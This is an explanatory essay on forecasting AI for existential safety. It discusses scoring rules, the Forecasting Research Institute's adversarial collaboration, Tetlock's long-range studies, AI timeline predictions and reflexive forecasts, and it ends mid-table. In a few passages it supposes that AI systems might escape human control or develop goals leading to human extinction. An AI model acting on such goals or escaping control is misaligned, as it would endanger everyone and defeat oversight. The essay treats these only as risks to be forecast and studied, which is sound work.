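# Forecasting AI for existential safety: why prediction fails and what analytical methods can add

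## What existential safety asks of a forecast

Existential safety is the aim of preventing human extinction, or some other loss that would be just as permanent. With artificial intelligence (AI), the worry is mostly about systems more capable than today's, so anyone working on the problem needs a view of which systems will exist and whether people will still be able to stop them. Forecasting AI for existential safety means trying to form that view in a way others can check. Researchers have tried extending measured trends, modelling what drives progress, polling experts and working through how harm could come about. None of these methods has much of a track record on questions of this kind. Even with better methods, a forecast that gave extinction too low a probability could not be corrected after the event, because nobody would be alive to do it.

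*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines how each of twenty-nine directions of technical research might help humanity survive. In the preface, Critch and Krueger write that they know of no technical research agenda that discusses extinction risk from AI at length, and they offer four possible reasons. First, survival involves so many present and future stakeholders that a single researcher can hardly pursue it. Second, computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do. Third, most work that bears on extinction also bears on smaller safety problems, and authors present it as work on those problems because they are more concrete. Fourth, the idea of AI causing extinction entered public life as a science-fiction trope, and journalists kept drawing on the fictional versions, which put some academics off.

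They reply to these four briefly. They will not try to forecast the future of technology unilaterally, and they invite others into the discussion instead. They say they will write about risks openly. They count the overlap with everyday safety problems as an advantage, since it gives people with different worries something to work on together. They propose to move past the science fiction "toward more deliberate and analytical methods", but the preface does not list those methods. For each research direction, the body of their report gives a motivating scenario, some existing work to build on and a passage on harmful side effects, but they call this procedure "highly rudimentary".

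At about the same time, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked experts in economics, technology forecasting and AI forecasting which questions and methods researchers should prioritize. Of the 32 they invited, 15 took part. The participants considered statistical methods such as trend extrapolation more promising, and judgmental methods (surveys, prediction markets, forecasting tournaments) a useful supplement. One of their highest priorities was validating forecasts that had only partly come due, which suggests that researchers had done little of this checking by then.

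The complaint about science fiction is now dated. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, discusses loss of control over AI as a pathway to extinction and cites the open letter on the subject that many leading technologists signed in 2023. More academics are now willing to discuss the matter, which is a gain, but this doesn't make their predictions more accurate.

### Forecasting and steering

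Critch and Krueger separate forecasting from steering. They think it is very difficult to forecast whether a particular line of research will raise the risk to society, but that researchers may still be able to steer their work in safer directions if they pay attention to what could go wrong. Similarly, an engineer can decide to fit a relief valve to a boiler knowing only that boilers can burst, roughly how they burst, and that a valve is cheap. For every research direction, Critch and Krueger describe side effects that might happen and ought to be avoided, and they say they are not forecasting that these will happen.

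Critch and Krueger ask whether people will coordinate once powerful AI systems are widespread. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist can point to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of competing firms' trading algorithms. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which precedent will hold. Instead, they make the value judgement that it is wise to work out ways for many people to share control of many AI systems before the world needs them. They write that the most useful pessimism "renders its own predictions invalid by preventing them".

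A warning is hard to score if people act on it. Suppose a laboratory holds back a system because of a warning, and nothing bad happens. The record then looks the same as it would if the warning had been groundless. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another occurs, at least makes the claim specific, such as "if the laboratory releases this system without further safeguards, there is a 10% chance of a particular harm". But if the laboratory holds the system back, the condition is not met and nobody can check the forecast.

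Steering still requires some forecasting. Somebody who steers must predict that one direction will be safer than another and decide how much effort the danger deserves now. Critch and Krueger also rely on forecasts. They cite a survey in which AI researchers, on average, gave an even chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They conclude from the wide spread of answers, and from the general expectation that this would happen this century, that some research on the risks should start immediately. They do not rely on a precise date or a precise probability of disaster.

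*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the gap between "might" and "will" with a six-sided die. Only three faces have been seen: one has a star and two are blank. Going by those faces, 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star. But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, so the evidence supports just 1/6 confidence that a star will come up. All three hidden faces might also have stars, so the chance could be as high as 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from ignorance, and looking at the hidden faces would close it. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly of this sort, with randomness playing a smaller part.

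The 4/6 matters a great deal to someone who wants to steer, but it is also the easiest of these numbers to abuse, because the less people know, the fewer outcomes they can rule out. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for policymakers, objects that governments must prioritise, and that they do not worry much about alien invasions. An official with ten possible catastrophes to consider and money to address two cannot rank them just by knowing that all ten are possible. The official also has to make some judgement of how likely they are, whether or not anyone writes it down.

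### Forecasts, speculation and keeping score

A forecast is a statement about the future that is precise enough to check, ideally with a probability attached. Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise say that a forecast's target should be well specified and open to unambiguous evaluation. Their favourite success comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards in their 1995 AI textbook. They extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. A sceptical reader could inspect the data, redo the extrapolation and, two years later, compare the prediction with the result.

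The word "speculation" is best kept for a claim about the future whose reasoning from evidence to conclusion cannot be checked. A forecast can therefore also be speculation. "There is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100" has the form of a forecast, with an event, a date and a probability, but its support is speculative if its author cannot show how the evidence leads to 10% rather than 1% or 40%. The subtitle of the essay on unreliable probabilities describes this problem as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Speculation can still draw attention to a danger that nobody had considered, but it cannot show how large the danger is.

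The simplest way to estimate a probability from evidence is to use a base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened in the past. Calculating one requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to count. Critch and Krueger use a base rate to set aside natural causes of extinction. Natural causes have not driven humans extinct in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating a chance from a limited record, adds one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the count. That gives (0 + 1) / (100 + 2), or just under 1%, for the next century. They call this use of the rule naive and treat the result as an upper bound.

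The argument from humanity's long survival explicitly assumes that nature has changed little over those centuries, so the next century will resemble the last hundred. This assumption fails for AI because no earlier century contained such machines. A long record without disaster is reassuring only about dangers that were present during that time. Urbanomic's *Future Trajectories* recounts Aristotle's view that people had already discovered nearly everything, many times over. Anyone who believes that must also believe that humanity has already met every danger and survived. Humanity's own records also could never include its extinction, because no one would be left to write it down.

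When the outcomes of forecasts become known, there are two standard ways to judge the forecasts. One is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance, about a fifth occur. A single event cannot show whether someone is calibrated. Calibration is also fairly weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can achieve it by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning.

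The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. If an event really has probability q and the forecaster states p, the score to expect is

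q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster has no control over the q(1 − q) part. The other part vanishes when p equals q, so over many questions forecasters do best by stating what they believe. For events that happen a fifth of the time, a forecast of 20% has an average score of 0.16, while a forecast of 0.12% averages about 0.20. This difference is small, and it takes many resolved questions to distinguish it from noise.

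### What the forecast is about

People who argue over when AI "arrives" often have different events in mind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, divide the matter into three stages:

- **Capability existence:** a system with a given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
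- **Operational deployment:** organisations have worked that ability into widely used products or workflows, but broad social effects have yet to appear.
- **Societal transformation onset:** the ability begins to have a measurable effect, on a significant scale, on things like productivity, labour markets or national security.

Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because a technology's economic effects can lag its adoption. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will necessarily take as long, since software spreads through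 existing networks and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

The gap between a capability and its use is disputed. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an essay in Asterisk, compares the views of two camps. One wrote a scenario in which AI radically transforms the world within a decade, while the other, Kapoor and Narayanan, expects something closer to the gradual spread of electricity. Both thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would beat human experts on every capability benchmark that the leading companies then reported. Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. The other camp accepts that test scores overstate usefulness but disagrees with them about how much.

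Sarma and colleagues end their sequence at transformation. Existential safety also concerns a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover, and that could happen earlier in the sequence. They point out that dangerous capabilities can have consequences before wide deployment, and Critch and Krueger argue that AI could cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. A forecast could therefore give the correct date for AGI without establishing when the danger starts or whether it ends in disaster.

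The clearest demonstration comes from *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven "skeptics" included nine superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts in the field, recommended by staff at the project's funder and members of the effective altruism community. The participants read, argued and forecast for eight weeks, and their median answers at the end were as follows:

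| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics and the concerned hardly differ in their forecasts of that capability, but their forecasts of catastrophe differ by a factor of about 170, so nearly all of their disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI exists. If the catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's median for catastrophe by its median for powerful AI puts the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI at around 0.13% for the skeptics and around 23% for the concerned.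 This arithmetic is rough, since medians do not strictly combine this way.

The groups disagreed on how long it would take AI to get from the 95% threshold to abilities far beyond those of humans in all relevant domains. They also disagreed on how commonly AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The Institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the figures don't represent the general distribution of opinion. They do show that a person can consistently expect very capable AI soon and still think extinction this century very unlikely.

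Waiting will do little to settle which group was right about catastrophe. If none occurs by 2100, the skeptics' 0.12% forecast will earn a Brier score of about 0.0000014 and the concerned group's 20% forecast will earn 0.04 (lower is better). But the concerned group also gave that outcome an 80% probability, compared with the skeptics' 99.88%. The outcome is therefore only about 1.25 times as probable under the skeptics' forecast, which is weak evidence after a wait of more than seventy years. If a catastrophe does occur, the 20% forecast will score better, at 0.64 compared with nearly 1, but in the case of extinction nobody will be alive to calculate the scores.

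## Why long-range technology forecasts go wrong

The obvious way to decide whose judgement about AI to trust, without waiting until 2100, is to check how well people did with earlier long-range forecasts. Researchers have produced fewer usable results on this than one might expect, and most concern subjects other than AI. The results still show several ways a forecast can fail, some of which are worse for AI than for other technologies.

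### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that part of the future is unpredictable as a matter of logic. He was attacking what he called historicism, the idea that history follows laws from which people can work out its next stages. He had the main arguments of *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935, but he thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface, which the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". His argument has five steps:

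1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of historical development that works like theoretical physics and supports predictions.
5. The main aim of historicism is therefore mistaken.

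A commentary in Mises Wire identifies the second step as the key one. Popper's reason for it was that nobody can predict their own future discoveries. If someone could work out today, by sound reasoning, a theory that scientists will discover in 2040, that person would already have the theory, and it would no longer be a discovery of 2040. The same holds for a computer, or for a society of people and computers making predictions together.

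The argument seems right, but it covers less than step 3 suggests, because it applies only to what predictors will themselves come to know. A teacher can often predict what a pupil will learn next month because the teacher already knows it. The argument still holds for discoveries that are new to everyone, since no one knows them in advance.

Popper's argument also applies only to the content of a discovery. Anyone who can state a future theory already has it, but someone can predict when a machine will reach a certain score without knowing how the machine will work. Russell and Norvig could forecast the chess match by extending a line through past ratings, without knowing how engineers would gain the next few hundred points. Popper accepted that science can rule some events out, though he did not think it could narrow the future down to a single outcome. A forecaster who extends a measured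 trend and attaches a probability does not claim to predict a single outcome either.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws a similar distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress that comes from a lot of work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Even the predicted release dates of video games, which take plenty of creative work, are usually not absurdly wrong. The paper's extreme example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which averages over the work of many engineers. Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. AI may be even harder to predict, because mathematicians at least know what they have to prove, while nobody has a list of the insights AI might still need.

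A forecast based on grind is only as good as the case for thinking that grind will be enough, and Armstrong and Sotala do not conclude that people should trust all such forecasts. They found many predictions of the form "Moore's law, hence AI", in which AI arrives once computers match some figure for the human brain, such as its number of operations per second. Often the predictor never argued that a computer that powerful would be intelligent without further discoveries, so the prediction can be wrong about AI even if it is right about the hardware.

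They also propose a test for trends whose causes are unclear, which is to imagine that history had gone a little differently in some respect the model ignores and ask whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law does well, since it seems to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson's model does less well. He uses the dates of past economic revolutions to argue that another is due, which makes sense only if those revolutions were more or less bound to happen when they did. Someone who thinks the industrial revolution depended on a historical accident has to reject the model or give up that belief. The test can't show which is right, but it reveals an unstated assumption in the model.

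The danger from a powerful AI system will depend partly on what researchers have learned about controlling it by the time it is built, and a capability trend does not contain that information.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Popper's argument explains why some forecasts must fail, but to find out how often forecasts do fail, somebody has to check them. Luke Muehlhauser tried to do this for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Most of the arguments he had seen were anecdotal. People who believed in long-range forecasting listed old predictions that now look prescient, while people who did not believe in it listed old predictions that now look silly. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that past forecasting exercises are hard to learn much from, and gives seven reasons:

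1. Forecasters often word their claims too loosely for anyone to judge them.
2. Where the wording is precise, the information needed to check it may be missing, untrustworthy or hard to find.
3. Forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence, so nobody can check their calibration.
4. There is usually no baseline. Anyone can build up a good record by predicting easy things, so a checker needs to know how well a naive method would have done on the same questions, such as extending a straight line or polling educated people at the time.
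5. Forecasters had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies went back to check them.
6. When one method does beat another, the design of the study rarely shows why.
7. Past exercises may differ too much from the forecasts that somebody needs today.

Some old forecasts are precise enough to check. One from 1972 was that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and one from 1980 was that the world population would be 6.35 billion that same year. But a 1964 forecast was that automation would advance by 2000 from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. If beating people at chess counts, the forecast came true in 1997,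 but on a broader reading people could argue for years about whether it did.

Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

The third and fourth obstacles matter most in the best-known case. In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became a founding text of professional futurism. It lists one hundred technical innovations as "very likely" in the last third of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight people with experience across the sciences to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had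 been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reviews these results. The panel's top-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and cheap, high-capacity communication "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". The second forecast is right about the capability and tentative about the method, roughly as one would expect if Popper's argument applies only to content. The lowest-rated forecasts included human hibernation lasting months or years and mining with nuclear explosives. The panel agreed least about the vaguest items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

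It is hard to say whether 45% is good. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, so there is no way to tell which of them looked obvious at the time. The result is easier to assess as a test of confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation somebody responsible could argue "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. If they put a 90% chance on every item and 45 out of 100 came true, their average Brier score would be

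0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% every time.

Muehlhauser considers a more generous reading, in which "a great likelihood" meant 65% to 90%. Even at 65%, the score would be about 0.29. He prefers the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener call even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from 17% to 83%, so the hundred more likely items should all have been above 83%. Kahn and Wiener also say that they are not trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future", but Muehlhauser takes this disclaimer to cover the book's broad scenarios and not the list. That seems fair, though a reader who thinks the whole book was meant to stimulate thought will find the overconfidence less damning.

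Albright's was one of a handful of systematic checks that Muehlhauser found. Fye and colleagues (2013) collected old technology forecasts whose dates had passed and judged which had come true. Kott and Perconti (2018) did something similar for long-range forecasts of military technology. Muehlhauser thought the methods of Fye and colleagues were especially transparent, so he commissioned the same team to do a follow-up on long-range forecasts only. The carbon dioxide and robot examples above come from the spreadsheet for that follow-up, Mullins (2018).

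All of these studies ran into several of the seven obstacles. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared their results with a "null model" of random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find it convincing. A random choice among three fixed answers is right a third of the time, but there is no obvious rate at which a random claim about the technology of 2000 would come true, since this depends on how bold the claim is. Without that rate, a high share of correct forecasts could mean that the forecasters were skilled or just cautious. It would be a mistake to apply the success rate from any of these studies to a forecast about AI.

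### How accuracy falls with distance

The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to avoiding these problems. In the 1980s and 1990s he asked specialists in politics for probabilities on precisely worded questions, and he reported their accuracy in a 2005 book. By then, hardly any forecasts of ten years or more had reached their target dates. Muehlhauser notes that accuracy five years out had only declined towards chance, and by less than he had assumed, although people often cite the book as showing that experts do no better than chance at that range.

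In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question for a slightly different set of 21, and another 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would secede. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and avoided questions that were unreasonable to ask in 1997, such as who would be president of the United States in 2022, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would have nuclear weapons.

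People counted as specialists if the topic was a substantial part of their professional work or, in 1997, if they had written about it. There were 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, along with 9 specialists on borders. The others were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better). The "base rate" columns show the score a forecaster would get by giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the change happened. This is a demanding standard because no forecaster could have known that share in advance.

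| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The scores in every column get worse as the forecasts reach further ahead, partly because fewer events happen in 5 years than in 25, and rare events are easy to score well on. Comparing the forecasters with the base rate is more informative. The nuclear specialists had about a third of the base rate's error at 10 years and about half at 25. On borders, both groups had about two-thirds of the base rate's error at 5 and 10 years, but close to nine-tenths at 25 years, when their knowledge of particular countries was adding very little.

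The nuclear specialists forecast proliferation more accurately than the others without predicting it everywhere. Over 25 years they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country did declare itself a nuclear power and 9% to the rest. The others gave 52% and 13%. When a specialist put the chance of proliferation above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On this topic the specialists also exaggerated the danger less than the others did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate it because this makes their field look important.

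Why did expertise help with bombs but not with borders? The explanation that Tetlock and colleagues find more plausible is that building a nuclear weapon has well-defined engineering requirements, while political science has no comparable account of what makes a border move. They suggest that a few questions might reproduce most of the specialists' judgements:

- Does the country have an active weapons programme?
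- Does it believe that its existence is under threat?
- Can alliances or treaties calm its fears?
- Can sanctions, strikes or economic help persuade it to stop?

One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build nuclear weapons but that strong forces held most of them back, and named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about. Tetlock and colleagues also considered whether the rushed conditions explained the poor forecasts about borders, but the nuclear specialists worked under the same conditions.

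This is weak evidence for an explanation that covers only two topics. The successes on nuclear weapons all come from India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested in 2006. A sceptic can say that the specialists' preconceptions happened to suit the period. Tetlock and colleagues checked how far the result depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired the bomb, and the specialists' edge grew slightly. They concede that they asked fairly easy questions in a calm period. They also had not designed the study carefully, because they expected to find so little skill in 25-year forecasts. Forecasters answered on a scale with steps of 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero.

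The study undermines the claim that long-range forecasting is always hopeless. It also suggests that the questions about AI worth asking far ahead are those with known physical requirements that outsiders can observe. Sarma and colleagues rate the growth of computing power as one of the more robust signals about AI for a similar reason, though they add that it is necessary for new capabilities but may not be sufficient. How governments and companies will behave once they have very capable systems looks more like the question about borders.

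The forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. A low estimate is not always a mistake, because the risk of an event may change over time. Where it is a mistake, it makes a steady danger look much smaller over a century than it is. An event with a 1% chance each year has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a hundred years.

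The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is the study's closest question to existential safety. On average the nuclear specialists put it at 5% over ten years and 11% over 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated scores for an imaginary history in which a nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2007. There the specialists would have scored worse on the event that mattered most, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others, and their earlier record would not have shown this. The two groups gave nearly the same estimates for longer periods, about 30% over 50 years and 40% over 100, so listening to the better forecasters would not have given a reader a better estimate.

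Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with the logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) when an event to which the forecaster gave probability p happens. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, a modest difference. Their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6, and the penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. Forecasters who expect to be scored this way have a strong reason not to round a small risk of disaster down to zero. This does not help with extinction, but it could change how forecasters treat smaller disasters that might come first.

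### Dates for human-level AI

The nuclear specialists could examine a weapons programme and learn from past cases, but people who predict the arrival of human-level AI have had neither. Armstrong and Sotala worked from a collection of 257 AI predictions, which two researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had gathered from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for a machine with roughly human cognitive abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range and the median where the source reported several experts.

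The experts' dates often differed by fifty years, so at least one date in each such pair must be far off. Their dates were also much like those of non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI showed a similar pattern of waiting times.

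Armstrong and Sotala take this as a hint that experts and non-experts arrive at their dates in the same way, without much use of expertise. A date around twenty years away is convenient because it is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important and far enough off that nobody is likely to prove the predictor wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that the evidence for this motive is weak, and "in twenty years" is also a natural round number for someone who doesn't know. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker still. There are only 15 failures, and they are bound to be mostly old predictions or ones with short waits, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date fell before then.

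The Maes-Garreau law, which did badly as a theory, holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive at the last moment when they themselves could still benefit. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to the researcher Pattie Maes, who reportedly compared public predictions of "uploading", the transfer of a human mind into a computer, with the year each predictor would turn seventy, and found that they matched. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, formulated this as a law in 2007, but by his account nobody had kept the data.

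Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, using the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years either side of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts used a later version of the data to compare predictors' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If the pattern were real, older people would expect AI much sooner than younger people, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts treats this as some evidence that wishful thinking does not drive AI predictions in general. It allows that the pattern might still hold for predictions about uploading, since an uploaded mind might escape death, while the arrival of human-level AI would not obviously save anyone.

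So the predictors were probably not motivated by the hope that AI would save them personally. A more ordinary explanation fits the data about as well. Research on expert judgement finds that experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break a problem into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI don't get that quick feedback, because the event happens at most once and usually decades after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala recommend that forecasters make the task more like those at which experts succeed by dividing it into parts, writing down a model and making interim predictions that can be checked sooner.

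This advice is sensible, but Sarma and colleagues point out a limit. Someone may be well calibrated about whether an AI system will score above 90% on a particular test next year and still be badly calibrated about when machines will match people in every area. Good interim scores show that a forecaster understands near-term progress, but they are weaker evidence that the forecaster can predict a distant outcome that nobody has defined well. The study of border changes also shows that skill at five years can mostly disappear by 25.

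### Forecasts that change what they are about

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts, because investors, researchers and governments read it and act on it. Social scientists call this reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues describe how optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may discourage investment and slow it down.

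The main example of a self-fulfilling forecast is Moore's law, which concerns the chips that AI runs on. It began as an observation about past progress, but chip companies came to use it as a schedule. In the 1990s the US industry association built its technology roadmaps around it, and suppliers, manufacturers and investors planned accordingly. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. This partly explains why Moore's law became one of the most successful technology forecasts ever made. It also makes that success weak evidence of how well forecasts do when nobody is working to fulfil them.

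When forecasts are self-fulfilling, more than one can be correct. Suppose that a research programme has an 80% chance of success if investors fund it and a 10% chance if they do not, and that they fund it only when the published forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 80% would then be correct, but so would a forecast of 10%. Over many such cases, a forecaster who always published 80% and one who always published 10% would both look well calibrated, though the first would have helped to bring the technologies about and the second would have helped to prevent them.

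Self-defeating forecasts cause the opposite problem, and warnings about AI may be among them. In February 2019 OpenAI said it would hold back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because people might use it to deceive or harass others. It released progressively larger versions over the following months, and when it published the full model in November, it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay and publicity may have given others time to prepare, in which case the warning partly defeated itself, or the model may never have been very dangerous. The lack of strong evidence of misuse is consistent with both explanations, a problem that also arises with other warnings that people act on.

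When people react to a forecast in certain ways, no published forecast can be right. For example, a regulator might block an AI system if the published chance of serious harm is above 20%. Suppose the real chance of harm is 30% if the system goes ahead and 5% if the regulator blocks it. Any forecast above 20% causes the block and is then too high, because the real chance falls to 5%. Any forecast of 20% or less lets the system through and is then too low, because the real chance is 30%.

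The problem here comes from the sudden cut-off at 20%. If people become more careful gradually, a correct forecast may exist. If the real chance of harm is 30% when the published forecast is zero, and falls by half a percentage point for every point in the forecast, then a forecast of 20% is correct, because publishing it lowers the real chance from 30% to 20%. To find that number, however, the forecaster must know how people will react, which seems closer to predicting borders than to predicting bombs. A forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, 30% if the system goes ahead and 5% if the regulator blocks it. Neither depends on what the regulator decides, but only one can ever be checked against what happens.

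Reflexivity also makes agreement among forecasters weaker evidence than it appears. Sarma and colleagues note that the people who forecast AI and the people who build it share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If a laboratory sets its budget by a popular forecast, and forecasters then raise their estimates because the laboratory is spending more, the new estimates partly repeat the original forecast. Ten forecasters who agree for this reason provide much less evidence than ten who reached the same date independently.

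## Extending measured trends

A forecaster can avoid relying on anyone's opinion by plotting a measured quantity over time and extending the line, as Russell and Norvig did with chess ratings. Anyone with the data can test this method with a hindcast, which forecasts a past period using only the data available before it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran thousands of hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies and derived a formula for how quickly the errors should grow. None of the 53 was an AI system, but the results give some idea of how far ahead it is reasonable to extend a trend.

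### How errors grow in a cost trend

Farmer and Lafond begin with three sources of electricity. Over 150 years the price of coal has fluctuated by about a factor of three, with no lasting trend. Nuclear power has become two or three times more expensive. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 money) to 82 cents in 2013. A sceptic in 2013 could still have asked how anyone knew that solar panels would go on getting cheaper.

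Their answer starts from a simple model. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost, so that a cost falling by the same percentage every year follows a straight line. Then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ, the drift, is the average change per year, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift, and its shocks are permanent. If a shortage of silicon raises the price of panels this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price. Fitting a straight line instead assumes that the price will return to the line, which makes distant forecasts look more certain than they should.

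To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value of y and add τ times the average change over the past m years. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks pile up, and the estimate of the drift is a little off, so each further year repeats the same mistake. The expected squared error is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where the first term comes from the shocks and the second from the misjudged drift. With five years of past changes (m = 5), the formula gives:

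| Years ahead (τ) | From new shocks (τ) | From misjudged drift (τ²/m) | Total | Typical error, in multiples of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
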